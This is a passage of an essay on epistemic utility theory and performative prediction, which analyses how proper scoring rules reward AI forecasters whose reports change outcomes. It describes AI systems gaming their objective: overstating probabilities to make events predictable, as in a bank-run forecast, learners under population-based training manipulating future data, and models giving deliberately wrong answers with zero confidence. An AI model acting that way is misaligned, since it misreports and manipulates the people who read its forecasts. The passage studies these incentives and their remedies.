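Konek and Levinstein also use the unconditional method and accept that it leaves no good option in such cases. In their version, Alice will certainly get the promotion if her credence is less than one half, and certainly won't otherwise. Whatever her credence, she knows that another would be more accurate, so she can't avoid being irrational. They compare this to a person choosing between two buttons that pay money into her account, where a machine reads her preferences and always pays more for the button she doesn't prefer. They argue that if practical rationality can be impossible to satisfy, rationality in belief can be too.

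According to Carr, Joyce replied to Caie by separating the act of adopting credences from the state that results. One might advise a person to take a sufficiently beneficial pill even though it will make them choose irrationally later, and still call the later choice irrational. Similarly, adopting credences of 0.5 and 1 might be good to do even though they are bad credences to have. Carr finds this plausible for Caie's case but not for her original handstand case. There, assessment given adoption recommends a credence of 0 or 1, and both are coherent, so the resulting state has no obvious defect.

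She therefore thinks Caie's case gives little evidence about which method is right. It tests a method where no coherent credence is self-supporting and every answer looks bad, since one must either be incoherent or have coherent credences that one should abandon as soon as one notices them. She thinks cases like Leap are more informative, because uncertainty seems perfectly reasonable in them.

In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie later acknowledged that assessment given adoption can require people to accept epistemic bribes, hold incoherent credences and violate conditionalization. He did not think these results clearly refuted it, since a simple theory that works well in ordinary cases may be worth keeping despite some surprising results. His new objection is that the method often can't be applied. To calculate expected accuracy given adoption, a person needs credences about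 what would happen if they adopted each set of credences available to them, and they may be unable even to entertain some of those possibilities. Caie argues that in many such cases the method permits every set of credences, forbids every set or gives no verdict, even though some sets are intuitively reasonable and others are not.

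## The case for unconditional assessment and the objections to it

Caie's objection is a reason to doubt assessment given adoption, but anyone who gives up that method still needs a reason to use unconditional credences instead. Konek and Levinstein offer one. Their argument has three steps:

1. A belief is good to the extent that it fits the world, whereas an act is good to the extent that it changes the world for the better.
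2. Rationality in belief depends on which beliefs a person has, not on the acts by which they come to have them.
3. To judge whether credences are rational, one should therefore estimate how well they fit the world as it is, leaving out what adopting them would change. This means weighting outcomes by unconditional credences.

### Fitting the world and changing it

The contrast between beliefs and acts comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. A desire is like the list, because if the man picks up margarine instead of the butter on it, he has made a mistake and should change what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's record, which is itself mistaken if it lists butter when the basket contains margarine.

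Konek and Levinstein conclude that a belief is good because of its accuracy, not its effects. Suppose God believes that there is light when there is none, and the belief causes light to appear. Once there is light, the belief is accurate and therefore good, but it gets no extra credit for having produced the light.

They express this difference in two measures of value. Let D(w) be the desirability of an outcome w. With L(b, w) for the loss of credences b, as before, the measures are

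value of act A in w = [P(w | do(A)) / P(w)] × D(w)

value of credences b in w = −L(b, w).

The ratio in square brackets measures how much the act helps to bring w about. For both acts and credences, one estimates the value by multiplying by P(w) and summing over all outcomes. For an act, P(w) cancels and leaves P(w | do(A)) as the weight. If accuracy is all that makes an outcome desirable, the result is the causal version of expected accuracy given adoption. For credences, nothing cancels, so the result is unconditional expected accuracy.

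The basketball player's case shows the difference between assessing a credence as a belief and assessing its adoption as an act. Her chance of scoring rises from 0.5 to 0.8 if she adopts a credence of 0.8. As a belief, that credence has an expected loss of 0.34, calculated with the original chance of 0.5. Adopting it makes scoring 1.6 times as likely and missing 0.4 times as likely, so the act has an expected loss of 0.16.

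The two measures also disagree in Imps, where Emily can make ten hidden children come out by denying that she sees a child in front of her. Whatever she now believes, she should judge that the most accurate credences include certainty about the child she sees, but also that denying that she sees the child is the best act if accuracy is all she wants. Konek and Levinstein think this is why people feel torn about the case. They compare it to someone with good evidence that their partner is cheating, who might be better off persuading themselves otherwise. Bringing about that belief could be sensible even though the belief would be irrational.

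The unconditional method accounts for some effects of belief. Emily knows her present credence and how it affects the children, so her estimates already include the effects of that credence. They leave out only the effects of switching to a different credence.

### Does rationality in belief extend to acts?

Konek and Levinstein support the second step by pointing out that many acts, such as building a particle accelerator or reading your sister's diary, affect how accurate a person's beliefs will be. Someone who respects her sister's privacy may end up with less accurate beliefs, but nobody would call her beliefs irrational for that reason. They suggest that acts of adopting a belief are no different. Assessing them by their consequences is a practical matter, even if accuracy is the only consequence that counts.

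A defender of assessment given adoption could reasonably reply that norms of belief apply by definition only to beliefs, and so not to diaries. A rule for investors can require them to maximize their wealth without governing whom they marry, although marriage affects wealth too. The diary example therefore shows that the norms must be limited in scope, but not that their scope excludes acts of believing.

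The second step also has a drawback. If rationality applies only to states, people can use it to judge that they are in a bad state, but not to decide what to do about it. Konek and Levinstein accept this, but add that one can still call an act of believing rational in a loose sense if it leads to a state that the person would have no reason to leave.

### Can a theory that aims at accuracy ignore the effects of belief?

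Marxen objects in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* that if the norms of rational belief are binding because they promote accuracy, they should take into account how adopting a belief affects its accuracy. Konek and Levinstein answer that a belief's effects are not what makes it good. Marxen replies that effects can matter to the pursuit of something valuable even if they are not what makes it valuable.

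His example is a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value. Suppose both are worth $20,000, but the new one will lose $3,000 as soon as the trader owns it. The trader values a car for its market value, not for how it came to have that value, but he should still take the loss into account when deciding which to buy.

Konek and Levinstein could accept the point about cars, since buying a car is an act. The analogy counts against their view only if having rational beliefs is also a matter of acquiring something. But they invite that reading when they describe the norms of belief as means to an end, because people normally choose a means for what it will bring about.

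Carr prefers the unconditional method but argues that the aim of accuracy can't justify it. In her handstand case, you know that your chance of success will match your credence, so you know that a credence of 1 would be perfectly accurate if you adopted it. Yet if your present credence is 0.5, the unconditional expected loss of a credence of 1 is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. When you know a quantity's value for certain, its expected value should equal that value, so 0.5 can't be the loss you should expect from adopting a credence of 1.

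The discrepancy arises because the unconditional formula includes outcomes in which you are certain you will succeed but then fail, even though you know this cannot happen. Carr says the formula makes sense only as a measure of how close some numbers are to the truth, whether or not they are anyone's credences.

She still prefers the unconditional method because it fits better with following the evidence. What the yoga teacher tells you is symmetrical between success and failure, and so is a credence of 0.5. It would be strange if the evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. However, she thinks this is a reason to give up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy, and that the unconditional method still needs its own justification.

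Carr also describes a case in which the unconditional method itself gives odd results. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that tomorrow you will have a credence of 0.7 in rain, and you are now assessing what to believe tomorrow about your own credence. If you do have that credence, being certain that you have it will be perfectly accurate. But by your present weights, that certainty has an expected loss of 0.5, while a credence of 0.5 that you have it has an expected loss of only 0.25. Even if you have a credence of 0.7 in rain, the unconditional method therefore ranks being unsure of this above being certain of it. Konek and Levinstein avoid this problem by making the strong assumption that people always know their own credences.

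Konek and Levinstein admit that their method sometimes "requires rational agents to leave accuracy on the table". They defend it by comparing two ways of giving your partner a birthday present that she wants. You can pay attention to what she likes and buy that, or you can buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may produce a better match, but in the wrong way. In their view, rational beliefs similarly promote accuracy in the right way, by fitting the world.

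This is a good account of why the bribe in Imps seems irrational. But accepting it means accepting part of what Carr and Marxen say. If it matters how a belief comes to be accurate, then accuracy alone doesn't explain which beliefs are rational, and Anscombe's shopping list example has to explain the rest. The example shows that we should correct a false record instead of changing the world to match it. It is less helpful for choosing between several records, each of which would be true if the detective wrote it down.

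### Defending assessment given adoption against bribes

The most obvious objection to assessment given adoption is that it implies Emily should take the bribe. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, reply that this result comes from scoring too few propositions. Emily also has credences in combinations, such as "the child in front of me is there and the first hidden child will come out". If she takes the bribe, her credence in that combination falls from 0.5 to 0, even though the combination becomes certain to be true.

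With only one hidden child, there are four possible combinations of who is on the grass. If Emily believes what she sees, she has a credence of 0.5 in "both" and 0.5 in "only the visible child", and her total Brier loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If she takes the bribe, she is certain of "only the hidden child" when the truth is "both", and her loss is 1 + 1 = 2. With n hidden children, her loss is 1 − 1/2ⁿ if she believes what she sees and still 2 if she takes the bribe, so adding children never makes the full bribe worthwhile. Joyce and Weatherson prove that taking the full bribe also lowers accuracy under many other proper scoring rules.

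However, they compare only full acceptance of the bribe with complete refusal. They suspect that smaller departures from the evidence will often still pay, and the original case confirms this. With x for Emily's credence in the visible child and p = 1 − 0.5x for each hidden child's chance of coming out, her expected loss over all 2,048 combinations of the eleven children is

1 − (4x − 2x² − 1) × (p² + (1 − p)²)¹⁰.

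This is 2 at x = 0 and 0.999 at x = 1, but 0.994 at x = 0.4. The difference between the last two values is small, but under assessment given adoption she should still doubt the child in front of her. Scoring combinations rules out the most extreme bribe but doesn't solve the general problem.

Joyce and Weatherson's point about combinations is also useful for evaluators. Suppose Ankita is sure that a storm is coming and gives it a 75% chance of arriving on Wednesday and 25% on Thursday. Bojan is sure there will be no storm, so he gives 0% for both days. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score the days separately, Ankita's loss is 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 and Bojan's is 1, although only Ankita expected a storm. If we instead score "storm on Wednesday", "storm on Thursday" and "no storm", Ankita's loss is still 1.125 but Bojan's is 2.

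According to Marxen, Pettigrew instead defends assessment given adoption and explains why its verdict on Imps seems wrong. He argues that people judge whether a belief is rational by checking whether it fits the evidence, because this is much easier than calculating expected accuracy. This shortcut works well when beliefs don't affect their own accuracy, which Pettigrew thinks is nearly always the case. It fails in bizarre cases like Imps, so intuitions about such cases are unreliable. The philosopher Daniel Singer offers a similar explanation, according to BJPS Review of Books' *Daniel J Singer, Right Belief and True Belief*. He argues that people rely on the rule that a belief is right if it is true, which usually gives the correct answer but is strictly false.

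### Painful Prep

Pettigrew's explanation is plausible for mind-reading children, but Marxen presents a more ordinary case. Sony has to take a mathematics course that requires unpleasant preparation. He will do well if he prepares and badly if he doesn't. When he is highly confident that something will go badly, he can't bring himself to prepare for it. His history shows a 50% chance that he will avoid this pessimism, so the evidence seems to support a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly.

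A credence of 0.5 has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happens. If Sony instead became certain that he would do badly, he would almost certainly skip the preparation and do badly. If his chance of doing badly were then 98%, his expected loss would be only 0.02, so a credence of 0.5 is irrational under assessment given adoption. The unconditional method weights the outcomes by his present credence of 0.5. Certainty of failure then has an expected loss of 0.5, which is higher than 0.25, so under this method he should stay at 0.5.

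Marxen doesn't calculate the score for certainty of success. If that certainty would reliably prevent the pessimism, it might score just as well, and the case would resemble Leap. This can't happen in another of his examples, in which about 40% of Friedrich's days at work are terrible. If Friedrich is certain that a day will be terrible, he gets depressed and the day is terrible. If he is certain that it won't be, there is still a significant chance that it will be. A credence of 0.4 that the day will be terrible has an expected loss of about 0.24, while certainty that it will be has an expected loss of about zero. If optimism left a 30% chance of a terrible day, certainty of a good one would have an expected loss of 0.3. Under assessment given adoption, Friedrich should therefore be certain that his day will be terrible.

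Marxen argues that these beliefs seem irrational even when they aren't bad for the people who have them. If he were certain that there was about to be a loud noise, he would shout to warn his partner, and the shout would be the loud noise. The belief would be accurate and do him almost no harm, but it would clearly be irrational to have it without evidence.

He gives many more everyday examples, including a teacher who would email her students and stay at home if she were sure she would miss class. He argues that if such cases are common, the shortcut Pettigrew describes would often be wrong, and so not a good one. A defender could reply that the shortcut is still much less work than calculating expected accuracy. But an intuition about a mathematics course is harder to dismiss than one about children who read minds, regardless of how common such courses are.

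Joyce has another defense, which Marxen also discusses. People use their credences to make decisions, so credences they would abandon as soon as they adopted them are useless. Joyce therefore lets one set of credences rule out another only if the person would still prefer it after adopting it. This answers the objection from the bribe in Imps, because once Emily had taken the bribe, she would prefer to be certain of all eleven children. It doesn't help Sony, because once he is certain that he will do badly, he has every reason to remain certain, and that certainty can still rule out his credence of 0.5.

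Marxen raises a further problem with the example of a physicist who receives strong evidence that her son has committed a terrible crime. If she believes he did it, she will be too upset to write a grant proposal that would let her answer most of her research questions. If accuracy is the goal and later accuracy counts, she should disbelieve the evidence. Joyce and Weatherson reject this conclusion because they think the goal is to be accurate now. They distinguish accurate beliefs from beliefs that cause accuracy later. Marxen replies that a theory on which accuracy is the goal should explain why later accuracy doesn't count.

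The unconditional method handles all of these cases well, including the physicist's. Its main weakness is that its verdicts are hard to justify. Assessment given adoption has a simple justification, but it gives verdicts that are hard to accept.

### Why the unconditional method can't choose between coherent credences

The unconditional method has another limitation, which arises even when beliefs don't affect the facts. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, every coherent set of credences has a better expected score than any other when the expectation is calculated from those same credences. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in rain expects a loss of 0.16 from that credence and 0.52 from a credence of 0.8. For someone with a credence of 0.8, the figures are reversed. Each expects to be more accurate than the other, and the formula doesn't show which of them is right.

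This self-recommendation is often considered a virtue. *When Propriety Is Improper* (Blackwell and Drucker, 2017) describes an argument by David Lewis for requiring it. If you trust a method that rates another as more accurate, you should follow its advice and trust the other instead, so a method you can keep trusting must recommend itself. But this argument shows only that failing to recommend itself is a defect in a method, not that every method that recommends itself is good.

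Blackwell and Drucker point out that some coherent credences are plainly irrational. A person could be certain that a coin's chance of landing heads is 1 and also certain that it will land tails. This breaks no axiom of probability, and under a strictly proper rule the person expects their own credences to be the most accurate. Konek and Levinstein's rule about known chances would correct these credences, but it is an addition to the scoring rule, not a consequence of it.

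A more ordinary case is a person who realizes that they made a mistake. Suppose that, given a low barometer reading, someone should have moved to a credence of 0.6 in a storm but carelessly moved to 0.3. By their present credence, 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.21 and 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.30, so under the unconditional method they should keep 0.3. Yet it seems rational to correct the mistake. Discovering the mistake could count as new evidence, on which they should conditionalize. Blackwell and Drucker reply that this works only if the person already had suitable credences conditional on making such a mistake, and rationality doesn't require people to foresee every mistake they might make.

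Carr adds that self-recommendation holds only for the unconditional quantity. On the causal version of assessment given adoption, nobody with an intermediate credence in the handstand case expects that credence to be the most accurate, even under the Brier score. So when a system's credence affects the outcome, an evaluator can't cite the scoring rule's strict propriety as a reason for the system to keep that credence.

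### From beliefs to reports

Actual outcomes can distinguish between credences even when each has the best expected score calculated from its own probabilities. If it rains on 80 out of 100 days, a forecaster who always says 80% has an average loss of 0.16 and one who always says 20% has an average loss of 0.52. An evaluator who scores an AI system on real events therefore doesn't have to rely on the system's own estimate of its accuracy.

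But outcomes also come after the reports, and the reports may have influenced them. Suppose an AI tutor tells 100 students like Sony that they each have a 98% chance of doing badly. They believe it, and 98 of them do badly. The tutor's average loss is about 0.02. If it had said 50%, its average loss would have been 0.25 regardless of how the students did. The evaluator's average estimates the expected loss given that the tutor makes the report, so ordinary scoring favors the discouraging forecast. The average would still estimate this conditional loss even if we decided that unconditional credences are the right weights for assessing beliefs.

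Konek and Levinstein, Carr, Marxen and the others write about what people should believe, not about how to reward an AI system for its reports, so any conclusion about reports is an inference from their arguments. The most important difference between a belief and a report is that a report is an act, which gives people information they may respond to. If Konek and Levinstein are right that beliefs should fit the world and acts should improve it, their case for assessing beliefs unconditionally does not extend to reports.

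It doesn't follow that evaluators should reward reports for being accurate once people have responded to them. On Konek and Levinstein's account, the value of an act depends on everything the person cares about, so accuracy is the right measure only for someone who cares about nothing else. The people who run the tutor presumably want the students to pass. Suppose 98 out of 100 students would do badly if the tutor said 98%, but only 30 would if it said 50%. The 98% report would have a much better Brier score, but 68 more students would do badly.

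Some philosophers already apply a similar idea to statements. *Counterfactualism Handout*, which defends judging beliefs by what would be true if one held them, mentions Barnett's proposal that you may assert something if it would probably be true once you had asserted it. The tutor could then tell a student that she will do badly, because saying so makes it likely. If encouragement worked equally well, the tutor could also tell her that she will do well. Since the rule permits both statements, the tutor has to choose between them on some basis other than accuracy.

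An evaluator may still want to know what the system believes before its report has had any effect. The case for unconditional assessment applies to that belief, but an ordinary scoring rule can measure it only if the report cannot influence the outcome.

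## What a proper scoring rule rewards when the report changes the outcome

Keeping a forecast secret would stop it from influencing the outcome, but most people who ask for one want to read it and act on it. Their actions may make it performative, meaning that it influences the outcome it predicts, like the forecast of default that puts off lenders. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, does something instead of describing something.

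The reaction function f gives the probability f(p) that the event happens if the system reports p. For a sealed forecast, f is constant because the report doesn't affect the event's probability. A report p is self-consistent if f(p) = p, which means it is still right once people have read it. If f is continuous, at least one such report exists. If changing the report always changes the event's probability by a smaller amount, there is exactly one.

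### Forecasts that have moved their outcomes

The best-known example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the US semiconductor industry used the forecast as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies planned their research around it. Gordon Moore said that such a forecast "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows it will fall behind if it doesn't keep up with the forecast. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can say how fast chips would have improved otherwise.

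Credit scoring works in the other direction. Customers who learn what a model looks for can change their finances to get a better score, and the model's predictions then stop working. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. That is too strong for a forecast that nobody sees, but a reasonable default for one that many people will read.

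More people are reading AI forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI forecasters as far cheaper and quicker than a team of superforecasters, which makes people more likely to consult them. Some systems also trade on their own forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) repeats a startup founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Trades on that scale can move a market price, which other people read as a forecast.

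### Accuracy and predictability

With a reaction function, the expected Brier loss of a report p is

expected loss = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

These are the same error and unpredictability terms as before, but both now depend on the report, so a system can improve its score by making the event easier to predict as well as by being right.

Suppose f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p. The self-consistent report is 0.6, which has no error and an expected loss of 0.24, all from unpredictability. If the system reports 0.61 instead, the event's probability rises to 0.602. The report is now wrong by 0.008, which adds only 0.00006 to the expected loss after squaring, while unpredictability falls by 0.0004, so the slight exaggeration lowers the expected loss. The expected loss is lowest, at 0.2393, when the system reports about 0.633 and the event's probability is about 0.607.

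That gain and the distortion are both tiny. If the audience is more responsive, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the self-consistent report is still 0.6.

| Report | Probability of the event | Error term | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Here the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1. The system does best by reporting that the event is certain, although it knows that the probability will then be 80%.

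Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives a condition that every best report strictly between 0 and 1 must meet:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½).

The left side is how much the report overstates the event's probability, and f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. A best report can be self-consistent only if the slope is zero there or the report is exactly one half. The condition also applies when a higher report makes the event less likely. If f(p) = 0.72 − 0.2p, the self-consistent report is again 0.6, but the best report is about 0.586, which makes the event's probability about 0.603. The system understates the probability to make the event more likely, and therefore more predictable.

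*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post that became the paper by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, explains the incentive by comparing it to betting. In a version that matches the first example, a trader can buy one contract at each price from 51 cents upward, and each contract pays $1 if the event happens. When she has bought ten, the price is 60 cents and the event has a 60% chance, so a trader who couldn't influence the event would stop. But each further purchase she makes raises the chance by 0.2 percentage points. The next contract costs 61 cents and is worth 60.2, a loss of 0.8 cents, but the ten contracts she already owns gain 2 cents in total. She keeps buying until the price is about 63 cents. Buying honestly up to 60 cents gave her a stake in the event, as honest reporting does for the forecasting system.

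### Other scoring rules have the same problem

John McCarthy's 1956 paper on proper scoring rules explicitly assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event, as Boeken and colleagues point out. Oesterheld and colleagues drop this assumption and show that, for any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function under which that probability is the only self-consistent report but another report has a better expected score.

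The proof begins with the reaction function f(p) = p, under which every report is self-consistent, so the expected score depends only on p. Under a strictly proper rule, this score is a strictly convex function of p, a curve that bends upward everywhere, so it rises in at least one direction from any point between 0 and 1. The proof then chooses one such point and tilts f slightly so that only that probability stays self-consistent. A report that scored better before the tilt is now a little inaccurate, but it still scores better if the tilt is small enough. With f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, for instance, only 0.6 is self-consistent, and its expected Brier loss is 0.24. A report of 1 produces a probability of 0.96 and an expected loss of 0.04.

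To see whether such reaction functions are rare, Oesterheld and colleagues consider reaction functions drawn at random. They assume that the functions and the scoring rule are smooth, and that the random process does not favor any exact combination of value and slope. Then, with probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best. The condition above shows why for the Brier score, since a report that was both would need a slope of exactly zero or a value of exactly one half. The result doesn't cover reports of 0 and 1, which can be both self-consistent and best. For example, Bob, whose chance of jumping the chasm equals his confidence, could report a probability of 1 and be right.

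The condition limits the best report's inaccuracy, |p − f(p)|, to half the steepest slope of the reaction function under the Brier score, and to about 0.22 times that slope under the logarithmic score. The best report can reach these limits even when it has little influence on the outcome. If f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2p, the self-consistent report is 0.875, but the best report under the Brier score is 1, which makes the event's probability 0.9. The logarithmic score discourages such claims of certainty because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the best report under the Brier score is again 1. Under the logarithmic score it is about 0.82, which makes the event's probability about 0.71.

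In simulations with two outcomes and linear reaction functions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the largest inaccuracies matched these limits for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes the inaccuracy fell, since a very responsive audience makes almost any report come nearly true. In the example with a slope of 0.9, the report of 1 is wrong by only 0.04, but it raises the probability of the event from 0.6 to 0.96. An evaluator who checked only calibration would see a slightly overconfident forecaster and miss the much larger effect on the world.

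They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear reaction functions. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100, equivalent to two of the five probabilities each being wrong by about 7 percentage points. In a quarter of cases it exceeded 0.138. These results suggest that the problem isn't confined to examples built to show it, but they don't measure how inaccurate a real system would be, because the audiences were invented. The strength of the influence correlated only weakly with the inaccuracy (0.31).

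### A newspaper's forecast of a bank run

When several reports are self-consistent, the scoring rule also has preferences among them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, and the reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so those three reports are self-consistent. Each would be accurate if reported, but they lead to very different futures for the bank. Their Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The score therefore rules out 0.6 but gives the same loss to a 10% and a 90% chance of a run, since both are equally predictable.

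If the system can report any number, the tie no longer holds, and the best report is 1, which produces a run with probability 0.946 and has an expected loss of 0.054. The best report at the low end is about 0.03, which leaves an 8% chance of a run and has an expected loss of about 0.078. A system trained to minimize its Brier loss on this question would report that a bank run is certain, and it would nearly always be right.

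Under any strictly proper rule, a self-consistent report that lies between two others scores worse than at least one of them. Rules that treat the two outcomes alike, such as the Brier and logarithmic scores, always give the more extreme report a better score. But an evaluator can choose a rule that treats them differently, such as the loss (p − y)² + y, where y is 1 if there is a run and 0 if not. This is the Brier score plus a penalty of 1 for a run, and it is still strictly proper because a forecaster without influence can't change the penalty. Under this rule, the three self-consistent reports have expected losses of 0.19, 0.84 and 0.99, so the system would prefer the safe bank.

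That is a better result for the bank's customers, but it comes from telling the system which outcome to bring about. The system also still has an incentive to misreport, since the best report under this rule is about 0.02 while the chance of a run is 0.08. And someone has to decide in advance which outcome is better for every question the system will answer.

### Rules that keep reports nearly honest

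For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows a limit on the slope of the reaction function can make the inaccuracy as small as they like. The trick is to use a rule under which misreporting costs a great deal compared with what the forecaster stands to gain from either outcome. One such rule, written as a score so that higher is better, is

score = e^(Kp) × (1/K + y − p).

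Under this rule, the inaccuracy is at most the steepest slope divided by K. If the slope never exceeds 0.5 and the evaluator tolerates an inaccuracy of up to 0.01, K has to be at least 50.

The drawback is that the penalty for a small misreport varies enormously with the true probability. With K = 50, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Training on this score would give an AI system little incentive to learn to distinguish 48% from 52%. For a human forecaster, the bonus might have to range from a few cents to millions of dollars. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that it gets exponentially worse as the guarantee gets tighter. The rule above also rewards the system for making the event more likely, so in the bank example it would favor a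 report close to 0.9.

This solution does not work with three or more outcomes. For any given limit on the slope, there is some level of inaccuracy that no proper rule can prevent. When there are only two outcomes, a report can only be too high or too low, and the exponential rule penalizes both errors heavily. A system forecasting three outcomes can also move its report sideways, to one that would earn the same expected score if it were honest. An audience might respond to that move in a way that improves the score, and no proper rule penalizes such moves heavily enough everywhere. Many practical forecasts have more than two outcomes, including forecasts of prices and of elections with several candidates.

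### Paying a flat fee and auditing

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds a second source of pressure on the forecaster. The evaluator can audit the forecaster, as a court might demand a bank's internal documents, and penalize it if the report differs from what it knew. Chan counts a report as honest if it matches the baseline probability, which is the probability the event would have if nobody read the forecast.

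In Chan's "drift" model, the report pulls the probability towards itself. With b for the baseline probability and a for the strength of the pull,

f(p) = ap + (1 − a)b.

The two linear examples above have this form, with b = 0.6 and a equal to 0.2 or 0.5. The baseline probability is also the self-consistent report here, so Chan and Oesterheld and colleagues would agree on the honest answer. Suppose now that larger misreports are more likely to fail the audit, so that the expected penalty is (k/2)(p − b)². If k is large enough, the best report under the Brier score is

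b + a(2b − 1)/(k + 2 − 4a),

unless this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. For a = 0.5, the system reports 0.7 when k is 1 and 0.61 when k is 10. Heavier penalties bring the report closer to 0.6 but never all the way, and Chan proves that the same holds for every strictly proper rule unless the baseline probability is 0, ½ or 1. The reason is the one that made small exaggerations pay without an audit. The penalty for a tiny misreport is proportional to its square, while the gain from a more predictable event is proportional to the misreport itself.

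Chan's remedy is to replace the scoring rule with a flat fee. The forecaster's pay then no longer depends on the outcome, so only the audit matters, and the best report is exactly b.

This removes the reason to manipulate the event, but it also removes the reward for learning about the event, and Chan acknowledges that a good scheme should encourage forecasters to learn. The audit also has to be more likely to catch larger departures from the baseline probability, so the auditor must already know something about the probability that the forecast was supposed to provide. It is also unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way. A developer could subtract a penalty during training, but would need a way to estimate what the system believed.

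The baseline probability can also be the wrong number for readers. Chan's "reversion" model describes an election in which a confident forecast leads the favorite's supporters to stay at home. The more extreme the report, the closer the result moves to an even chance:

f(p) = 0.5w + (1 − w)b, where w = 4(p − 0.5)².

If the candidate would win with probability 0.8 when nobody reads a forecast, publishing a report of 0.8 lowers the probability to about 0.69. The self-consistent report, which matches the candidate's chances after it is published, is about 0.73. Without an audit, the Brier score favors a report of about 0.68, which leaves the candidate with a probability of 0.76. Chan's scheme would reward the report of 0.8, which is correct if nobody reads a forecast but overstates the candidate's chances once it is published.

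### Do trained systems exploit their influence?

These results describe a system that finds the best possible report, and training might not produce such a system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive being present, meaning that some behavior would improve performance, and a learning algorithm responding to that incentive.

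In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step, both with an average of zero. The loss is the squared error, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes the other number's variance from the next one.

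Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this opportunity, because it adjusts each prediction towards the number that has just appeared and does not account for how the prediction affects later numbers. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This often produced learners that made the false prediction, although the loss function was the same. Learners that had made later numbers easier to predict had lower losses at selection, so they were copied more often.

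Recommenders trained this way in a simulated news feed showed a similar pattern, changing users' interests sooner and by more. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple test but not in the news feed.

When a system predicts part of itself, gradient descent can also make that part more predictable directly. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) trained image and text classifiers to predict their own internal states as an extra task. The networks became simpler and more regular, which made them easier to predict, and the effect grew with the extra task's weight in training. This is evidence that training can reduce unpredictability as well as error. But the networks were changing themselves rather than an audience, and the change was probably harmless.

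Language models have comparable control when they state their confidence that their own answer is correct, because they also choose the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains a model with a reward that is high for a right answer given with high confidence and for a wrong answer given with low confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained only on such a reward could give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Under the Brier score, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right, reported as 60%, has an expected loss of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer reported as 0% has no loss. They consider this a risk particularly for larger models, but do not report a model that learned to do it.

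Their solution is to add a point for a correct answer. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is y − (q − y)². An honest model whose answer has probability q of being correct expects

q − q(1 − q) = q²,

which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. This is the rule from the bank example with the sign of the extra term reversed. A preference about outcomes is easy to justify here because everyone wants correct answers. The logarithmic score doesn't work as a replacement. If the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model would expect a higher reward from a deliberate mistake, even with the extra point.

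Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on questions that required combining several facts. Adding the Brier score to a reward for correctness made the model much better calibrated and barely reduced its accuracy. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness, and it answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.0%.

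No published experiment seems to have shown a language model rewarded for accurate forecasts learning to influence outside events through its reports. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies self-fulfilling AI forecasts, such as a recession forecast that alarms investors, as a subject that still needs research. The gap may exist partly because developers usually train forecasting models on questions that have already resolved. A model's reports cannot change those outcomes, so training never rewards it for influencing events.

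That protection would weaken if developers trained systems on live questions while the public could read the forecasts. Even without such training, it could weaken if a company kept the forecasting systems with the best live scores and discarded the others. This selection works much like population-based training, and could favor systems whose reports happen to make events more predictable.

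## Which answer is honest when the forecast will be read

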